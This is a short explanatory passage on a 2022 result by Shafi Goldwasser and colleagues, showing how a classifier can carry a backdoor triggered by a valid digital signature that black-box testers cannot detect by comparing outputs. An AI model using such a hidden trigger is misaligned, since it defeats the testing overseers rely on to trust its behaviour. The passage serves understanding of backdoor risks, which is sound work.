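Some changes to a model can't practically be found by comparing its outputs with the original's. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues showed how to add a backdoor to a classifier using a digital signature, a cryptographic method that proves who sent a message. The altered classifier's answer differs from the original's only if the input contains a valid signature, which only the attacker can produce. Unless they can forge a signature, testers who can't look inside the two versions have no practical way to find even one input on which the versions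 differ, however often they run them.
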